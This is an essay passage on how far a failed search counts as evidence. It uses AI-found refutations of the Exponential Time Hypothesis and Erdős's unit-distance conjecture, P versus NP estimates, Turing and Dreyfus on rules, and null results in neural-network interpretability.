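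On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released such an algorithm. Their models had both arrived at a refutation on the same day, October 16, Geekweek reports in *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę*. For clauses of any fixed length, the algorithms decide whether a formula has a satisfying assignment, and even count the satisfying assignments, in about

2 to the power C × n × log log n / √(log n)

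steps, for some constant C. Leaving out C and using natural logarithms, the exponent is 0.71n for a million variables and 0.36n for 10¹⁰⁰ variables. It keeps falling as a fraction of n, so no constant c can satisfy the hypothesis. Williams told the news agency AFP that he felt vindicated, and Paturi's first reaction was surprise (The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

### Reading a count off a curve

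Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon published simpler proofs, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recommends starting with O'Donnell's. One of OpenAI's two methods is slightly slower than the bound above, but a reader can follow its outline with little more than school algebra. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, illustrate it with three variables and two clauses, "x or y" and "y or z". Five of the eight assignments satisfy both clauses.

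Each clause scores 1 if an assignment satisfies it and 0 if not. The product of the two scores, summed over all eight assignments, is 5. The clauses share y, so multiplying separate solution counts for each clause doesn't work. The method therefore replaces y in the second clause with a blend, (1 − T)y + Tz, where T is an adjustable number. With the scores written as polynomials, the total becomes 5 − 2T.

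At T = 1 the second clause becomes "z or z" and no longer contains y. The formula then splits into two independent parts, one with three solutions and the other with one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. Because the total is linear in T, its value and slope at T = 1 are enough to recover the true count at T = 0. The slope is −2, so the true count is 3 + 2 = 5.

For a large formula, the total is a polynomial of higher degree. The algorithm divides the variables into groups and picks several values of T at which each clause depends only on the variables in its own group and a few summaries of other groups, such as how many of their variables are true. For each combination of summary values, it can count within each group and multiply the counts. It also computes rates of change at these values of T, until it can reconstruct the polynomial and find its value at T = 0.

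Smaller groups reduce the computation needed for counting but require more summaries. Using fewer values of T requires more rates of change, which take a lot of computation. OpenAI's proof balances these tradeoffs so that the number of groups grows without limit as n grows. Each group then contains a shrinking fraction of the variables, and searching it exhaustively takes fewer than 2 to the power cn steps for any fixed c > 0, once n is large enough.

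### An advantage that begins beyond any real formula

The refutation does not help anyone solve an actual formula. OpenAI's paper doesn't give a value for the constant C. Dias and Lima calculate that if C were 3, the general bound would beat exhaustive search only for formulas with more than about 10¹²⁶ variables, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. They also traced the constants through OpenAI's proof for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, and found that it guarantees no advantage until the total number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

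Anthropic's algorithm instead rewrites a network of tables as a sum of networks that take less computation to evaluate, but it has the same drawback. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved it but estimates that, for general 3-SAT, it still overtakes the best earlier algorithms only at about 2 to the power 8.6 billion variables. Using a simplified model of the computation required, he also proved that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can beat the earlier ones below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

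People had built SAT solvers for more than fifty years and compared them in annual competitions, but no competition could have revealed an algorithm whose advantage starts at 10¹²⁶ variables. For this kind of algorithm, the practical search had a d of zero. Only theorists could have found it, and their chance depended on whether they tried anything like the right idea. The practical search is still good evidence that no simple program is vastly faster on hard formulas of a size people actually meet, and the new algorithms do not contradict that.

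The 3-SAT algorithms give nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT requires too many variables, according to Computational Complexity. In the 1930s, Karl Menger asked whether the problem could be solved without trying all n! round trips. An algorithm from 1962 does this in about 2ⁿ × n² steps. For 20 cities, that is about 400 million steps instead of 2.4 × 10¹⁸. It is still essentially the fastest known method for the worst case, as *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (2026) recounts.

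Problems that require a connected solution also seem out of reach. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that a natural way of expressing connectedness in a formula takes about n log n variables. Substituting that number into the new bound gives an exponent of about n × √(log n) × log log n, which is worse than n.

Researchers had used the 1999 hypothesis to show that hundreds of other problems are hard. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes falling back on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. It rules out only larger savings, such as an algorithm with 2 to the power n⁰·⁹⁹ steps. For large enough n, the new exponent is larger than n⁰·⁹⁹, so the new result doesn't contradict the older hypothesis. The paper proves that many of the hardness results still follow from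 the older hypothesis in a slightly weaker form. For satisfiability on planar formulas, for example, the 1999 hypothesis ruled out anything substantially faster than 2 to the power √n, and the 1990 one still rules out 2 to the power n⁰·⁴⁹.

Most of the support for the Satisfiability Hypothesis is again that nobody has found a faster algorithm. It makes a weaker claim than the 1999 hypothesis did, but anyone who relies on it has to explain why the same community would have found a larger saving when it missed a smaller one. One possible answer is that a larger saving would have shown up on formulas of ordinary size, but large constants could hide it too.

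### When belief directs the search

A conjecture can stay open for decades while hardly anyone looks for a counterexample. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n dots on a page can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* explains that nine dots in a line have eight such pairs and a 3 × 3 grid has twelve.

A large grid can have more pairs of dots one unit apart if the unit is longer than one grid step. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so with a unit of √65 steps, each dot that isn't near the edge is one unit from 16 others instead of four. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give even more pairs, but the gain grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so that for large n the number of pairs would stay below n¹·⁰¹, or n to any other fixed power above 1.

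In 2026 a model disproved this using algebraic number theory. There is therefore a fixed power above 1 that arrangements of n dots can reach for arbitrarily large n. OpenAI's announcement calls the relevance of algebraic number theory to the question unexpected.

People who believe a conjecture mostly try to prove it. For the unit distance problem, they had proved upper limits, and the best one, about n⁴ᐟ³, dates from 1984. In the eighty years without a counterexample, people probably did little searching for one, and those with the right number theory did even less. Anyone who took those years as evidence for the conjecture would have overestimated d.

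A reputation for difficulty has a similar effect. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once people call it hard, and he expects AI to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. Some evidence comes from a website that catalogues about 1,000 of Erdős's problems. Roughly 50 were solved in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, and several of the solutions took only a few pages or were no harder than a challenging homework exercise.

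Determined searches also miss things. A knot's unknotting number is the fewest times one has to cut the string, pass another piece through the gap and rejoin the ends to undo the knot. In 1937 mathematicians conjectured that two knots tied in the same string are never easier to undo than the same knots tied separately. András Juhász and DeepMind looked for a counterexample for at least a year and gave up. Mark Brittenham and Susan Hermiller then found one, and soon infinitely many, as SoylentNews relates in *Complex knots can actually be easier to untie than simple ones*. If someone had begun with p = 0.3 and given the first search a d of 0.8, the rule would have put the chance that a counterexample existed at 8%, which was reason to think one unlikely but not to rule it out.

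Some researchers deliberately work against their own beliefs. *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74* repeats advice, which it attributes to John Hopcroft, that people who spend the week trying to prove P ≠ NP should spend Friday afternoon trying to prove P = NP. Williams's slides describe a result that came from an unpopular belief. In 2010 he tried to speed up satisfiability by turning formulas into polynomials. The method failed for ordinary formulas but worked for a class of shallow circuits. Within a day of finishing that algorithm, he had used it to settle a notorious open problem about what such circuits can't compute.

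### Two estimates for P versus NP

Nobody has proved whether P equals NP, but people still have to decide what to assume. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, warns that insisting on proof can be too sceptical, because it discards real evidence.

Donald Knuth, a computer scientist known for his books on algorithms, concludes, unusually, from the lack of progress that P probably equals NP but the algorithm is so complicated that "nobody will ever know what it is". *Knuth on P v NP, god(s)* quotes the interview in which he said this. He compares the algorithm to those that the graph minor theorem guarantees exist.

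Knuth's position is consistent. If people could never find the algorithm, d is zero and their failure leaves p unchanged. But then a high p needs other support, and the graph minor theorem can't provide it. The theorem proves that algorithms exist for the problems it covers, and no comparable proof is known for 3-SAT.

In a 2014 interview, Knuth offered another reason. Polynomial time allows exponents of any size, so there are immensely many possible algorithms, and he finds it hard to believe that all of them fail. But the same algorithms are available for chess on an n × n board, where every polynomial-time algorithm provably fails. We can't infer from the number of candidates that one of them works unless we also know how likely each is to succeed.

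The claim that nobody will ever know the algorithm also needs qualifying. If P equals NP, Levin's search, which is already known, finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time. But people might never prove that it is fast, or identify the much better program that it would be running.

Aaronson is 96% confident that P does not equal NP. He was 97% confident until the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, when he dropped to 95%. He went back up to 96% after Anthropic and OpenAI proved that the permanent needs large algebraic circuits, a result that complexity theorists had seen since the 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. He therefore treated the refutation as about 1.7 times as likely if P equals NP as if it doesn't, and the proof as about 1.3 times as likely if P doesn't equal NP as if it does.

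One can check whether the first step is large enough. If P equals NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Someone who learns only that the hypothesis is false should therefore divide their probability for P = NP by the probability they had given to the hypothesis being false. If they had given P = NP a 3% chance and were 90% sure of the hypothesis, they should move to 0.03/0.1, or 30%. They should end up at 5% only if they had given the hypothesis a 40% chance of being true.

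Aaronson also learned that the new algorithms barely beat exponential time. Computational Complexity observes that they come nowhere near the running time that would give subexponential algorithms for all of NP. If such a slight improvement was almost equally likely to turn up whether or not P equals NP, then a small change to his estimate is right. That argument makes the estimate defensible, but it would be the only defence for someone who had been confident in the hypothesis and changed no other belief when it failed.

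The refutation should also lower d, because the belief that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm rests partly on the same people's failure to find better algorithms for the same problem. For someone who starts from a prior of 0.5 and uses only this failure as evidence, raising the probability that such an algorithm exists from 3% to 5% means lowering d from about 97% to about 95%. That reduction seems small given how surprising the refutation was.

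Past surprises are a weaker reason for keeping an open mind than they appear. In *Could We Have Felt Evidence For SDP ≠ P?*, Lipton argues for an open mind partly because mathematicians have guessed wrong before on famous questions. Lance Fortnow objected to this kind of reasoning in Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018), because it picks out a few results and ignores the vast majority that went as expected. He compared it to buying a lottery ticket because other people have won. He also wrote that complexity theory had seen no surprise of that size since the early 1990s. That is no longer true, but his main objection still holds, because one more surprise does not show how often experts are wrong. Measuring that would require counting all the conjectures that experts held with similar confidence.

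### Rules for human skill

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing considered a similar argument about people, that they can't be machines because no set of rules covers what a person should do in every situation. He distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which describe what a person does whether or not the person knows them. People could lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still be governed by laws of behaviour. Turing knew of no circumstances in which anyone could say, "We have searched enough. There are no such laws."

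Turing supported this with a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-digit number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Someone who saw only the replies had almost no chance of working out the program, so their failure would not have been evidence that no such program existed. Later work on pseudorandom functions made the same point under a precise assumption.

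Turing's example shows that d can be close to zero, but not that it always is. Where a search has found most of the comparable laws that exist, people can reasonably stop searching and conclude that there probably isn't another one.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi held that "we can know more than we can tell", and one of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side turns the handlebars towards that side. For a given lean, the curvature of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists don't know this rule, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride. Polanyi thus accepted that a rule exists, but doubted that a person's skill consists in knowing such a rule or that stating it would pass the skill on.

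In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus argued that experts respond to a situation as a whole and do not apply rules, even unconsciously. He took AI's disappointing progress as evidence that nobody could formalise such skills. Nearly all AI programs at the time consisted of hand-written rules. Their failure was reasonable evidence about the limits of such rules, but poor evidence about programs in general, because no programmer could have written most possible programs.

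Trained models can now translate, hold conversations and recognise objects in photographs, so programs for these behaviours exist and are efficient enough to run on ordinary computers, at least on the inputs people have tried. Anyone who inferred from the failure of hand-written rules that no program could do these things was mistaken.

The readability claim is still open. Nobody could state or teach a billion weights as rules, and decades of failure to write good translation rules are still some evidence that no set of rules is short enough to write down. Dreyfus's view could be right in this narrower form. Trained models also don't show how people do these tasks, because a model and a human translator may produce the same sentence by entirely different procedures. Polanyi's remark now applies to engineers, who can build a translation system without being able to say how to translate.

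### When researchers find no algorithm in a network

In interpretability, unlike in complexity theory, researchers can often measure d. They can apply a method to networks whose algorithm they already know, such as compiled test models, and count how often it recovers the algorithm. For someone who starts at 0.5, a failure on a new network then has these effects:

| Success rate on known cases | Probability that the network runs an algorithm of the kind sought |
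|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 |
| 52% | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.44 |
| Unmeasured | Anywhere from 0 to 0.5 |

The second row uses the success rate of MIPS, the method that extracts Python code from small networks. If MIPS found nothing in a new network, that would be only mild evidence that there was nothing to find.

The last row describes much of the work on language models. For example, Anthropic's researchers could not explain Claude 3.5 Haiku's behaviour on some prompts. Some of these cases may have a short explanation that the method missed, but nobody knows how many, because nobody has an independent list of the right explanations.

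A small test gives only a rough estimate of a method's success rate. If a method succeeds on nine out of ten test models, its true success rate might well be 70%, since a method with that rate would do at least as well about 15% of the time. A failed search would then leave the probability that an algorithm exists at 0.23 instead of 0.09.

A measured success rate is also useful only if the known cases resemble the new one. Breaking the weights into waves worked very well on networks that add modulo a prime, but at first it revealed no simple procedure in networks that multiply. Someone who applied the success rate from addition to multiplication would have been very confident that no such procedure existed. Success rates on compiled models probably overstate d for trained networks in the same way.

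The rule needs a correction if a method can also report an algorithm that isn't there. If it does so with probability f, the probability after a null result is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

With a prior probability p of 0.5 and a detection rate d of 0.9, raising the false-alarm rate f from 0 to 30% raises the probability that the algorithm exists after a failed search from 0.09 to 0.125. If f equals d, neither a failed search nor a successful one changes the probability. The swapping test with unrestricted non-linear mappings came close to this case, since it accepted an algorithm even in models with random weights.

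Researchers can make null results more informative by stating narrowly what they looked for. The first analysis of multiplication gave strong evidence that the network had no description with only a few waves when the numbers are in their usual order, and that conclusion was correct. It gave only weak evidence that no readable description existed, because the method could detect only one kind. Researchers can raise d for the broader claim by trying more kinds of description, but by Chaitin's theorem they can almost never prove that no short program for the behaviour exists.
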